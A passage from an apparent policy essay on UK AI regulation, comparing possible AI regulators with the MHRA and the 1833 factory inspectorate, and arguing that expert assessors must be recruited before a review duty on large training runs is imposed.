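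A better reply to the cost objection is that AI regulators could avoid some of the MHRA's difficulties. They would deal with only a handful of developers, and could learn of a large training run months before the first application arrived. Like the MHRA, they could reserve full review for the most dangerous tests and accept a trusted foreign regulator's findings for the rest. Fees to fund more assessors would be trivial for companies that spend billions on computers, but they would not solve the shortage of experts.

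That suggests recruiting the assessors before imposing the duty. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued from this that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws. The inspectors were backed by an Act of Parliament that let them enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but no such right.
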